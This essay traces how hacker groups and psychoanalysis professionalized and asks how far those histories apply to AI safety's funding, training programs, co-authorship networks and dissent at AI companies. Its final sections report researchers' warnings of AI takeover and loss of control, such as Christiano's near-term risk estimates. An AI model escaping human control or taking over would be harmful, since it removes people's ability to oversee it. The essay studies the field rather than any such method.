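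Popularizing the term "gray hat" also helped hackers gain legitimacy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021). People already called hackers who reported flaws to the manufacturer white hats, and those who exploited flaws for bad ends black hats. "Gray hat" gave a name other than "criminal" to people who defied companies but did not steal from anyone. Shaw (2000), in *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?*, credits groups such as Boston's L0pht with starting a debate about a third kind of hacker.

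Demand for security staff was also growing quickly because of the dot-com boom and, later, the attacks of September 11, 2001. Goerzen and Coleman doubt that officials would have trusted hackers then without the earlier campaigns. They may be right, but people who built careers through these campaigns have reason to remember them as decisive. Employers short of skilled staff might have relaxed their standards anyway.

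### L0pht goes into business

L0pht (pronounced "loft") began in 1992 because two hackers and their wives had run out of space. In Decipher's *An Oral History of the L0pht*, members recall renting a loft in Boston's South End to house old computers and the wives' hat-making business. Friends joined and shared the rent. One was a teenager called Kingpin, who had recently been in trouble with the police. His parents paid his share, about $50 a month, because they thought the older members were good for him.

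Some members then wanted L0pht to concentrate on computer security and pay for itself. One of the founders, Count Zero, preferred an anarchic collective "with no clearly defined purpose". Fisher (2018) records in *Microsoft Was Freaking Out* that Count Zero left around the time the others moved to a larger space in Watertown. L0pht was therefore already losing part of its founding culture while its members still had day jobs.

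In May 1998 L0pht's members testified before a Senate committee, in suits but under their hacker names, and said they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The members interviewed for Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) recalled being terrified, and one of them half expected the government to haul them away. Zatko had turned down earlier invitations but agreed after Senate contacts said they wanted to raise public awareness and offered to go over the questions beforehand. The group announced a flaw in the system that directs internet traffic, but it had already told the manufacturers, who had fixed it.

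L0pht's members now wanted salaries for doing research full time. They nearly sold the group to a consulting firm, which agreed to let them test its security during the negotiations. They got into the executives' voicemail and learned how much the firm would pay. After hearing the results, the firm never spoke to them again. In January 2000 L0pht merged with @stake, a new security company funded by venture capital.

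Other hackers called this selling out. In Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), Zatko defends the choice by saying that L0pht could have remained "the greatest garage band in the world" or accepted a slightly watered-down message and a much larger audience. But @stake's investors brought in a chief executive who didn't understand hackers, and he fired a L0pht member called Space Rogue. Kingpin, another member, still regrets that the rest of the group didn't fight the decision. "We went in as a group, and left as individuals," he says. Chris Wysopal, also a member, thinks they may have wanted something impossible, since hardly anyone then paid for the kind of research they had done at L0pht.

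### Why @stake dismissed Dan Geer

Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, was a respected computer scientist whose interest in the company had helped persuade L0pht to join. On September 24, 2003, he and six other experts published a report arguing that the dominance of Windows was dangerous, because a single virus could attack most of the world's computers. The next day @stake, whose clients included Microsoft, announced that Geer no longer worked there.

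The report almost certainly led to Geer's dismissal from @stake. In Verton's *CEO Responds on Firing* (2003), the chief executive says he told Geer after the report's release that the company no longer needed him. An unnamed @stake official, quoted in Stormwalker's *More on Dan Geer* (2003), said the issue was "ethics and respect for clients" and not the report's content. However, the company gave Geer's last day as September 23, before the report came out, according to Fisher's *Firing Spurs Unease* (2003). Fisher's *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (2003) reports the company's claim that its officials had not known about the report until its release. If both statements were true, the report could not have cost Geer his job, but given the chief executive's account, @stake probably settled on the earlier date afterwards.

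Nobody has shown that Microsoft asked for the dismissal, and both companies denied it. Geer thought the truth would be "forever impossible to ascertain". His co-author Bruce Schneier, who sat on @stake's advisory board, said that Microsoft "didn't have to call". A small company can guess what a large client would like. Geer also said that he had invited nine academics to join the report and all had declined because it was too risky for people in their position, although one told the same magazine that he had declined for other reasons.

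@stake also had an argument for firing Geer. Messmer (2003), in *Oh Dan Geer, where art thou?*, reports that Geer admitted he had not really briefed the company on what he would say. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals published the report. Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, says the association also funded it, which the report's authors denied. Many consulting firms would object if an executive joined a client's competitors in attacking that client. But Geer said @stake had congratulated him on equally blunt remarks in the past.

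Wysopal, who had testified to the Senate as Weld Pond, was now @stake's research director and explained its position to reporters. He agreed that a mixture of systems was safer but called the report one-sided. That may have been his honest opinion, but five years earlier he could have criticized or defended Microsoft without affecting an employer's income. Geer had a new job as chief scientist at a start-up by December, so speaking out did not end his career.

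### Who has the power when someone finds a flaw

The hackers publicly justified their work by saying it made computer users safer. The way they disclosed flaws is therefore a good test of whether they kept to that purpose. It also affects how much power they have over companies.

Under full disclosure, a hacker tells everyone about a flaw at once, without needing anyone's permission. The company finds out when its customers do and has to hurry to fix it. Schneier defends the practice in *Debating Full Disclosure*, arguing that companies won't spend money fixing secret flaws and that attackers can find them without help. The drawback is that less skilled attackers also learn of the flaw before there is a fix.

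Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. L0pht began to favor it after one of its associates published a serious flaw in Microsoft's web browser. Microsoft then emailed the group, offering to prepare a fix if it sent such information before publishing it. The hacker gives up surprise but can still publish if the company does nothing. This threat keeps the bargain fair, but someone on the company's payroll can't easily make it.

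Google, the US Defense Department and hundreds of other organizations now offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Hackers get money and a lawful way to work, but the organization usually decides whether a report deserves payment and how much. A hacker who searches for a month without finding a flaw earns nothing. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, describe bounty hunters as gig workers who carry much of the risk. Most of them deal with companies through a few large platforms, which they have to trust with their discoveries. In 2022 an employee of one platform, HackerOne, copied hackers' reports and submitted them under a false name to collect the rewards.

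Users may still be better off under the two later arrangements. Once a company reliably fixes what people report, publishing a flaw before the fix is ready puts users at risk for little benefit. Hackers who stopped publishing early had not necessarily abandoned their mission. But companies may slow down again when fewer people are willing to embarrass them. Researchers could measure this by comparing how quickly companies fix flaws with and without a publication date set by the finder.

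Many hackers still seem to care about more than money. *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026), a survey by Bugcrowd, another large bounty platform, found that 85% of hackers said reporting a critical flaw mattered more than being paid for it. But 65% had kept a flaw to themselves because they saw no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd sells companies a way to receive reports, so it benefits if the second figure is high.

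### The hackers who refused

Some hackers thought the new security industry was exploiting them, as Goerzen describes in an essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024). In 2001 an Icelandic group set up a website for what it called the Anti-Security Movement, which wanted hackers to stop publishing flaws. Its supporters argued that each publication armed unskilled vandals, who frightened companies into buying protection. Meanwhile, ambitious hackers gave away the underground's knowledge to improve their résumés. One contributor warned that a perfectly secure internet would be like a police state, because nobody could resist whoever controlled it.

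They had an unlikely ally in Marcus Ranum, a security expert who opposed hiring from the underground. Earlier critics had compared the practice to hiring burglars as bank guards. In 1999, Ranum objected that the industry was rewarding people for creating the problem it charged customers to solve.

The movement soon turned nasty. In 2002 hackers behind a campaign called Project Mayhem broke into the accounts of well-known white hats and published their emails. Their supporters' jokes about saving bugs became calls to kill white hats, along with racist and misogynist abuse. Onlookers pointed out that this helped security companies sell their services. At a New York conference that July, a hacker called Gweeds made the more serious argument that the industry was protecting corporations' power and property, while hackers had once used the word "security" to mean privacy and open access.

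The hackers who refused were less united and less high-minded than they appeared in their manifestos. Some belonged to a group whose members had founded a security company. Digit, an early supporter, admitted in 2003 that the real aim had been to keep security flaws for the people who found them. A closed group of hackers with secret access to other people's computers would not have protected ordinary users.

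But later hackers took up Gweeds's question of whom security is for. In 2015 someone using the name Phineas Fisher published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The files largely confirmed suspicions that it was supplying repressive governments, including Sudan's and Saudi Arabia's. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates such companies lawfully. Its founder was partly inspired by the Cult of the Dead Cow, so hackers can keep their old hostility to powerful institutions and still earn a salary, provided it doesn't come from the institutions they oppose.

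### What users gained and hackers lost

In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers of the 1990s with forcing companies to adopt practices that now protect people from fraud and identity theft. They also think that hackers "lost their oppositional edge" when they joined the industry. Besides the hackers' campaigns, Microsoft faced pressure from computer worms, which were doing its customers real damage by 2001. Outsiders could show that Windows was insecure, but only people inside the company could rewrite it, and former hackers were well suited to help.

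Shaming worked best against a single company with a reputation to lose, but no single company owned the internet routing system that L0pht warned the Senate about. Engineers later wrote a more secure standard, but Wysopal complained in 2018 that no one had adopted it.

Salaried security staff also work on a fairly narrow problem. Alex Stamos, who came up through @stake and later ran security at Facebook, said at a 2019 conference that most of the human harm done through technology comes from people using products as designed, for example to stalk a former partner or spread propaganda. Goerzen and Coleman add that a company's business model may invite the abuse, and that the company does not pay its security researchers to fix that. Bioethicists on hospital boards had a similar difficulty with questions about what medicine is for.

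The politics of L0pht's founders are easy to exaggerate. L0pht started as a storage room, and Zatko told congressional aides that he would explain how the technology worked but would not say which policies were good. The main things its members gave up were the freedom to embarrass any company they chose and the pleasure of working with friends on whatever interested them.

Some of the old social life survives at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, though critics in 2002 were already calling it a sideshow for the corporate customers of Black Hat, an expensive industry event also set up by DEF CON's founders. But people who had never fully belonged in the underground found a place in the professional field. Katie Moussouris, who had met L0pht's members when she was 15, later worked at @stake and became a leading figure in bug bounties. She understands why people mourned the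 purity of the craft, but she also points out that commercializing it made many careers possible.

Those careers are not equally open to everyone. Hackers can submit a bug report without a diploma, although 69% of those in Bugcrowd's survey had graduated from college. Ellis and Stevens found that bounty programs seem willing to take people of many backgrounds, but without giving them the job security and access that a company's own security staff have.

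## Did credentials make psychoanalysis less insular?

Sigmund Freud developed psychoanalysis in Vienna in the 1890s. The patient says whatever comes to mind, and the analyst interprets it to uncover wishes and memories that the patient keeps out of awareness. By the mid-1920s, aspiring psychoanalysts usually had to go through years of formal training, whereas hackers could build a reputation without a diploma. Psychoanalysts required each candidate to become the patient of a senior member. Credentials can open a field to outsiders, but for decades this requirement tied newcomers more closely to the people already in charge.

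### Freud and the dissenters

In 1902 Freud began meeting every Wednesday with four other Viennese doctors, including Alfred Adler. Their circle became the Vienna Psychoanalytic Society in 1908, and in 1910 it joined with groups in Zurich and Berlin to form the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA). According to *For a history of psychoanalysis' politics*, the IPA had no more than a hundred members in 1911.

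Freud wrote in *The History of the Psychoanalytic Movement* (1914) that he founded the International Psychoanalytical Association because he feared people would misuse psychoanalysis once it became popular. He wanted an official body that could declare, "this is not psychoanalysis," and whose local societies would train doctors and vouch for them. He also wanted a younger leader from outside Vienna, and chose Carl Jung of Zurich as president. The Viennese members objected fiercely, and Alfred Adler said he feared "a censorship and limitation of scientific freedom".

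Adler soon had grounds for that fear. He had come to think that neurosis grew out of a striving for power, while Freud traced it to repressed sexual wishes. In 1911 the journal that Adler helped edit announced that he was withdrawing voluntarily over scientific differences. Freud repeats this announcement in his history, but a few pages later writes that he was "obliged to bring about" the resignation. Adler left the Vienna society as well and founded a rival one. Jung also played down sexuality. The IPA re-elected him in 1913, although two-fifths of those present refused to support him. In 1914 he resigned and took the Zurich group with him.

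On paper, Freud defined psychoanalysis fairly broadly. It included any investigation that started from the facts of resistance and transference, even if the results differed from his own. Resistance is a patient's unwillingness to recognize painful truths, and transference is the strong feelings that patients develop toward their analyst. But Freud also compared Adler and Jung to patients who lose their insight when a new resistance takes hold. He admitted that analysis was poorly suited to argument and said he did not base any scientific criticism on it. Even so, a dissenter could hardly answer the comparison, because the theory predicted that people would reject it, and each rejection could count as evidence for it.

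Freud's better argument was that anyone could think and write as they wished but should not present a different theory as psychoanalysis. Patients do need to know what treatment they are paying for. But Freud was a party to the quarrel, and he also decided what counted as psychoanalysis.

In 1912 Ernest Jones, a Welsh neurologist, proposed that a few loyal followers form a secret committee around Freud. The first members were Jones, Karl Abraham, Otto Rank, Sándor Ferenczi and Hanns Sachs. They promised to discuss any departure from the basic theory among themselves before making it public. Letters from the winter of 1913–14 suggest that three of them planned the pressure that drove Jung out. A historian quoted in *For a history of psychoanalysis' politics* calls the committee's work "doctrinal vigilance" and thinks it held off internal dissent for almost a decade. The committee also took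 an interest in admissions, and in 1920 Ferenczi suggested that every society require applicants to give a lecture and let the other societies get to know them before admitting them. But the committee could not keep its own members in agreement, and Rank and Ferenczi both later fell out with Freud.

### How training could reproduce loyalty

Analysts in Berlin worked out the training system in the early 1920s. Candidates underwent analysis themselves, treated patients under supervision and attended seminars. The Oregon Psychoanalytic Institute's *OPI Candidate Handbook* (2024) describes the same three parts. The movement began requiring the personal analysis in 1922. Analysts had realized that their own unexamined feelings about a patient could distort the treatment, and they thought someone who had been a patient would be more likely to notice this.

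Only certain senior members, called training analysts, could analyze candidates. A candidate told his training analyst about his fears, his dreams and his doubts about his teachers. The analyst belonged to the institute that would decide whether the candidate graduated, and at many institutes also reported on his progress. A candidate who rejected an interpretation could not be sure whether the analyst would see a reasonable objection or resistance.

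The London institute was divided between the followers of Anna Freud, Sigmund Freud's daughter, and those of Melanie Klein. After about two years of analysis, candidates could choose a Freudian or a Kleinian course. Anna Freud said they always chose their own analyst's side, and she thought they were identifying with the analyst more than judging the theories. She led one of the two camps, and some candidates may have picked an analyst whose views they already liked, but that preference alone would not easily explain a choice without exceptions.

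### Kirsner's study of American institutes

The best-known study of this problem is by Douglas Kirsner, an Australian academic who wrote histories of the New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles institutes. He writes in *Life Among the Analysts* that he interviewed more than 150 members of the American Psychoanalytic Association, some repeatedly over several years, and transcribed about a million words. The analysts talked freely, but their institutes mostly refused to release documents, and Kirsner implies that he obtained some of his papers unofficially.

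Kirsner found that the worst conflicts were usually about who could become a training analyst. The formal requirements included selection by the institute and at least five years of practice after graduation, spent mainly treating patients. He calls the selection "anointment" because senior analysts passed on the status as if it were a special gift. In his view, analysts claimed to know much more than they did, and no agreed test could show who understood the mind best, so an analyst's standing depended on who had analyzed him.

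Training analyst status also brought in money, since candidates came for analysis four or five times a week and later referred patients to their training analyst. Most analysts were in private practice and relied on senior colleagues for referrals, and Kirsner thinks this led many to keep their criticisms mild. Critics of professionalization describe the same incentive problem, except that the analysts depended on one another for income rather than on an outside institution.

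The four institutes were organized quite differently. Chicago had a powerful director and a board of people from outside the profession. Los Angeles fought over Klein's ideas so bitterly that the national association almost closed it in the 1970s. Kirsner had expected to blame medicine's influence, but he came to think that institutes abroad had much the same quarrels whether or not they were medical.

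Kirsner's study has no comparison group, and university departments have patrons and feuds too. Many of the people he interviewed had taken part in the fights they described. But some of the profession's leaders agreed with him. Otto Kernberg wrote in 1986 that training too often took place in "an atmosphere of indoctrination". IPA members later elected him president, so they were evidently willing to honor a critic. Kirsner reports that the New York and Chicago institutes had become much more democratic by the late 1990s, but he thought the underlying problem remained. He wanted to abolish the position of training analyst. Candidates would choose their own analyst, who would have no part in judging them, and institutes would assess their papers and supervised cases.

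### Who could become an analyst

Freud did not think analysts needed to be doctors. In 1926, after the authorities in Vienna accused Theodor Reik, an analyst without a medical degree, of practicing medicine illegally, Freud published a short book defending "lay analysis". He argued that medical school taught students little about the mind and nothing about the history, mythology and literature that an analyst needed. He thought the real quack was a doctor who practiced analysis without training in it. He still wanted a doctor to rule out physical illness before a patient began analysis. Freud also had personal reasons, since Anna Freud, Rank and Sachs were not doctors.

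Most American analysts disagreed. They worried about quacks, and a medical degree made a strange new treatment respectable. In 1938 the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA) closed training to nearly everyone without a medical degree. It also set its first national training standards that year, according to its *Educational Standards*. The title of its later rules, *Minimal Standards for the Training of Physicians in Psychoanalysis* (1956), mentioned only physicians. Reik, who had fled to New York, founded his own organization.

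The restriction on training non-physicians was a claim to jurisdiction, and it lasted until four psychologists from outside the association sued in 1985. They argued that the association, the IPA and two New York institutes were breaking antitrust law by keeping competitors out of the market. Under a 1988 settlement, the American institutes opened training to psychologists and other non-physicians, and independent American institutes could apply to join the IPA. Freud had earlier failed to persuade the Americans to admit non-physicians, though he had had enough authority to push out Adler and Jung.

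### The free clinics

Psychoanalysis was once less of a luxury than it later became. At a 1918 congress in Budapest, Freud said that poor people had as much right to psychological help as to surgery, and called for free clinics. *Freud's Free Clinics* (Danto, 2005) describes how analysts then opened treatment centers in ten cities, including Berlin in 1920, Vienna in 1922 and London in 1926. Danto estimates that the first two generations of analysts gave at least a fifth of their work to poor city residents, including factory workers, servants and the unemployed. Analysts who owed hours to the Vienna clinic could give vouchers instead, and Freud helped fund the clinic this way.

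The movement did not begin with this social aim. Before the war Freud had thought that a very low fee did not make patients value their treatment more, and he changed his mind only as the Austrian empire was collapsing. Many younger analysts were socialists or communists, and they saw the clinics as part of building a fairer society.

The clinics also helped create the profession. Analysts standardized training at the Berlin clinic, and candidates there and elsewhere treated patients for free as part of their education. So formal training can't by itself explain why the social aims faded. The Nazis took over the Berlin clinic in 1933, and the Vienna clinic closed in 1938. Most central European analysts fled, many to the United States, where Danto says they played down their radical pasts. Otto Fenichel, who wrote a standard textbook, continued the political discussion with a few exiled friends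 through secret circular letters until 1945.

A revival then became less likely in the United States, because refugees joined a profession of doctors in private practice and anyone with a left-wing past had reason to be careful during the McCarthy years. But Danto notes that analysts in London and Paris still offer free treatment to residents, so a professional society can keep a social purpose if its members want to.

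### What training protected

Anyone can call himself a healer, and a bad analyst can do great harm to a person who has told him everything. The training system gave patients some protection, because their analyst had treated people under supervision and had spent years examining his own mind. Rao and Powell, who were chair and secretary of the national board that upheld these rules for 70 years, defend it in *From the Board on Professional Standards*. They credit it with work on ethics and candidates' welfare and with holding firm on how often patients came. Neither they nor Kirsner compare patients' outcomes. A researcher could test the defense by comparing patients of institute graduates with patients of equally experienced therapists who trained elsewhere.

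Expelled and disappointed members also founded new schools. Adler's followers staffed child guidance offices linked to Vienna's public schools. Karen Horney, who thought Freud had neglected the influence of culture, left the New York institute in 1941 after it restricted her teaching, and founded her own institute. Some of the colleagues who left with her later helped start the William Alanson White Institute. About seventy years later, the national association let both institutes affiliate. The association usually required at least four sessions a week in training, but it let the White institute keep its model of three if its candidates treated more patients under supervision.

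Patients and students could choose among many schools, so it is hard to call psychoanalysis as a whole closed to new ideas. But when an institute split, it lost the people most likely to object, and those who stayed had even less reason to reconsider their views.

### Why psychiatry moved on

According to Kirsner, psychoanalysts chaired half the psychiatry departments in the United States until the late 1960s. They then lost most of their influence in psychiatry. New drugs, first sold in the 1950s, relieved symptoms of severe mental illness that analysis had done little for. In 1980 American psychiatrists adopted a diagnostic manual built on lists of symptoms, with hardly any psychoanalytic explanation. Shorter talking treatments, such as cognitive therapy, cost less and were easier to test. By the 1990s four or five sessions of analysis a week cost about $500, and many insurers would pay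 for only a few sessions of any therapy.

Those insurers would have limited long treatment no matter how open the institutes had been. German health insurance, by contrast, has covered long courses of psychoanalytic therapy since 1967, and analysts there kept a larger role in health care, though their training system was similar.

Insularity probably made the decline worse. The institutes were separate from universities, and their highest rank went to people who spent most of their time treating patients, so an ambitious analyst had little reason to do research. When insurers and psychiatrists asked for evidence, the profession had few people who could supply it. Restricting training to doctors had brought prestige while psychiatrists admired analysis, but it left the institutes dependent on psychiatry for recruits as psychiatrists lost interest, while many psychologists who wanted to train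 had to go elsewhere.

### The American rules since 2017

The national board on standards closed in 2017. Rao and Powell explain in *Educational Standards* that institutes could then treat the IPA's requirements as guidelines and appoint training analysts locally, without inspections or an outside examination. Institutes that wanted the old, stricter rules could join a separate standards body, and seven of more than 30 had done so by the time of the board's last column. Some analysts had long wanted looser rules. In *Psychoanalytic Standards*, Jaffe called striving for the highest standards "a fatally flawed goal", although he was a training analyst himself.

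Local control can protect an inner circle as easily as national control can, but some institutes have loosened the old arrangement. The Oregon Psychoanalytic Institute's *Progression Committee Policies and Procedures* (2024) requires a candidate's analyst to leave meetings where that candidate is judged. BPSI's *Choosing a Personal Training Analyst* lets some applicants to the Boston institute stay with an analyst who is not a training analyst there. Both rules reduce the conflict of interest, though in Oregon the people judging the candidate are still the analyst's colleagues. The graduation rules also became hard for outsiders to follow. In 2023 the new president of the association's candidates' council found that nobody had collected them in one place, and the collection APsA (2024) published runs to more than 1,000 pages.

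The association has also opened its membership. In February 2023, 80.1% of those voting agreed to admit psychotherapists, academics and people still in training as full members, according to *APsA Significantly Expands Membership Criteria*. In *Psychoanalysis—More Than a Profession*, Glover (2024) describes the vote as the end of four decades of efforts to undo earlier exclusions. Therapists who trained outside the association can now apply if they show equivalent preparation, according to *Psychotherapist Committee Update* (Goldman and Fleming-Ives, 2025). A year after the vote, the association had 3,497 members, according to its minutes (APsA, 2024). About 77% of the clinical members were qualified psychoanalysts and only 9% were psychotherapists, so the psychoanalysts could still easily outvote the newcomers.

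In July 2025 the association gave up the special status it had held within the IPA since 1910 and became an ordinary component society. Prezant says in *Celebrating APsA's Growth in 2025* that candidates who start from August 2030 will follow the IPA's rules on online training. The association then asked its members to approve a new structure in a special election that ended on September 25, 2026. APsA's *Governance Structure* (2026) compares the existing board of up to 56 voting directors with a proposed board of 15, two of them members of the public. But APsA's (2026) proposed bylaws would bar the two public members from voting on educational matters, and the director representing psychotherapists from voting on the training of psychoanalysts.

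## How far do these histories apply to AI safety?

The American Psychoanalytic Association publishes its membership total, so anyone can see how many analysts it has and how many newcomers it has admitted. AI safety has no membership roll, so estimates of how far it has professionalized rely on job counts, grant totals, admission rates and lists of co-authors, each of which covers only part of the field.

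### How many people work on it

According to a September 2025 count, about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical research grew from 300 people to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

Readers found the count too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at Stuart Russell's Berkeley center said the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the count. Someone at another center, listed at 25, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The total is rough, but the growth in policy staff is probably too large to be an error. That growth is weak evidence about how insular the field is, because a field can triple in size by hiring its members' friends.

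The count listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, about 6% of the total. But in April 2026 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, judged that Anthropic employed a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from the largest share but not a majority in 2024. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, because there is no agreed way to weight skill. The count may have missed many company staff, and Chan may think a few people matter far more than the rest. One reader found his claim plausible for technical research but false for policy and forecasting.

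Chan didn't think this concentration was clearly bad, but he worried that if Anthropic was wrong about an important question, or reasoned badly because of profit or status, much of the field would share the mistake.

### Training places and donors

In summer 2022 MATS, the best-known training program, accepted a third of its applicants. Three years later it accepted about 4%, or 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS began as a student side project with five fellows in its first group. Its groups now have around 100 fellows. Some programs are easier to enter. In fall 2025 SPAR, which also matches beginners with mentors, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

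Low admission rates show that many people want these careers, but not whether the field is becoming less insular. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, and that its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and established nonprofits. The program evidently supplies staff well, but to measure insularity, researchers would need to know how many fellows already had an established career in another field, and whether fellows still disagree with their mentors when they leave.

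Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A rough tally of public grants puts its total giving to AI safety at about $400 million in 2025, more than 70% of what the field's known major donors gave. The tally leaves out government budgets and what companies spend on their own safety teams. A share this large gives many researchers a reason not to offend one donor, though it isn't evidence that the donor has ever punished criticism. Personal ties add to the dependence. Coefficient's chief executive disclosed in his letter that his wife had become a research manager at MATS, which Coefficient funds.

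### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a more direct measure of insularity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased software. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If authors in two groups of similar size chose collaborators at random, about half of collaborations would stay within a group.

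This is good evidence of a divide, but the headline figure exaggerates it. Just over half of the repeat authors had used terms from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller class them as "mixed". But the percentages they publish for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, so they probably left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side.

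Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few authors have very many co-authors, and it would exist even if the fields were not divided.

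Roytburg and Miller's study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears. Researchers who publish at conferences are probably the least isolated part of the field, so a fuller study might show a wider gap. It might also show that safety researchers often work with computer security specialists or statisticians, whom Roytburg and Miller did not treat as separate groups.

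### Dissent inside the companies

Some employees of AI companies criticize them in public, usually as they leave. In February 2026 safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Coxon, who was not a safety specialist, said in his statement that he had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its basic abilities. The statement appears in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026).

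Two people who stayed at Anthropic then supported him, which is better evidence that paid employees can dissent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger had published the milder 2025 warning under the name evhub, so he became blunter while still working at Anthropic. But in the statements Nolan quotes, neither man asked Anthropic to stop building AI.

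Other warnings from employees carried less risk. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Employees who signed alongside their bosses were hardly defying them. Company chiefs themselves called for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026). Dan Geer, by contrast, lost his job at @stake after criticizing a client whose business the company wanted to keep.

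Paul Christiano's case is harder to classify. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company's safety practices. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that when he announced the move, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

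In November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would control events as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also criticized security at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into internal systems.

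Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years as an employee, so joining the OpenAI Foundation's board has not made Christiano quieter than he was then. But Christiano also thinks the danger is closer now, and the foundation chose him after he had spent a long career warning about AI. His formal power is limited, since the foundation announced that he will be only a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself. He admits that few people share his view that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms for now.

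These people made the news partly because such statements are still unusual. Nobody has counted the employees who disagreed and kept quiet, so a few examples can't show how much criticism employees withhold because of their salaries.

### Founders who helped build the companies

People who already feared AI helped found DeepMind and Anthropic, and did some of the research that led to ChatGPT. Bioethicists, by contrast, did not found drug companies, and the Sierra Club did not build power plants. The atomic scientists are the obvious precedent, since many of them had built the bomb before they campaigned to control it. But the government owned the bomb and could keep making more without them, and none of them stood to get rich from it.

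Mission drift is harder to recognize when a movement's founders set out to build the hazardous technology themselves. A Sierra Club director who left to run a power company would plainly have changed sides. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic can say that she is carrying out the founders' plan, because MIRI originally hoped to build a friendly AI itself. Other early members mainly wanted to prevent extinction, and some of them now want nobody to build superintelligence. A historian would have to decide which early members' demands to use before comparing them with later ones.

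The same closeness affects the promises companies make. METR, the testing nonprofit, worked with Anthropic on a policy under which a company would stop development if tests revealed dangers it could not yet handle. By April 2026 Chan thought voluntary commitments of this kind were unlikely to hold. Other companies had adopted weaker versions, and Anthropic had made its own much less strict than the original proposal. Anthropic changed its policy openly, so this isn't mission drift. But a critic who helped design a company's promise has few ways to enforce it.

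### Employers who control the evidence

Government physicists and security consultants also worked for the institutions they might want to criticize. An AI company has less power over a critic than the government had over a physicist in 1950, because it can't shut the critic out of most jobs in the field by revoking a clearance. Coxon had already worked for two rival companies and was free to denounce both.

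AI companies control access to the models their critics study. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics. An environmental scientist who loses her job can still sample the river, but an alignment researcher who leaves a company may no longer be able to examine the model that worried him.

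The pay is also much higher than in the earlier cases. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that some people he wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and think that work is about as useful as the job he is offering. Nolan reports that in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Its shareholders would lose money if it stopped developing new models. The bioethicists Carl Elliott criticized earned far less from industry. If their fees could soften their criticism, the sums in AI should soften criticism more. That makes Hubinger's and Marks's statements more impressive and the silence of other employees harder to interpret.

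### Private money

The government paid for most early research on nuclear strategy and for the AIDS trials that activists wanted to change, but it funds much less of AI safety. Known donors gave the field roughly $550 million in 2025, several times the combined budgets of the American and British testing institutes. Transformer reports that federal funding agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which leaves nonprofits dependent on donors who fear advanced AI.

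Private donors can support criticism that a ministry would find awkward, but they can also lose interest, as the arms-control foundations did. In AI safety, some of the money depends on the success of the companies the field watches. Coefficient's chief executive expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. One new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI and may give about $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026. Donors like this could reduce Coefficient's share of the funding to little more than half. Grantees would then depend less on a single donor, but they might be no more independent of the industry.

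### Years instead of decades

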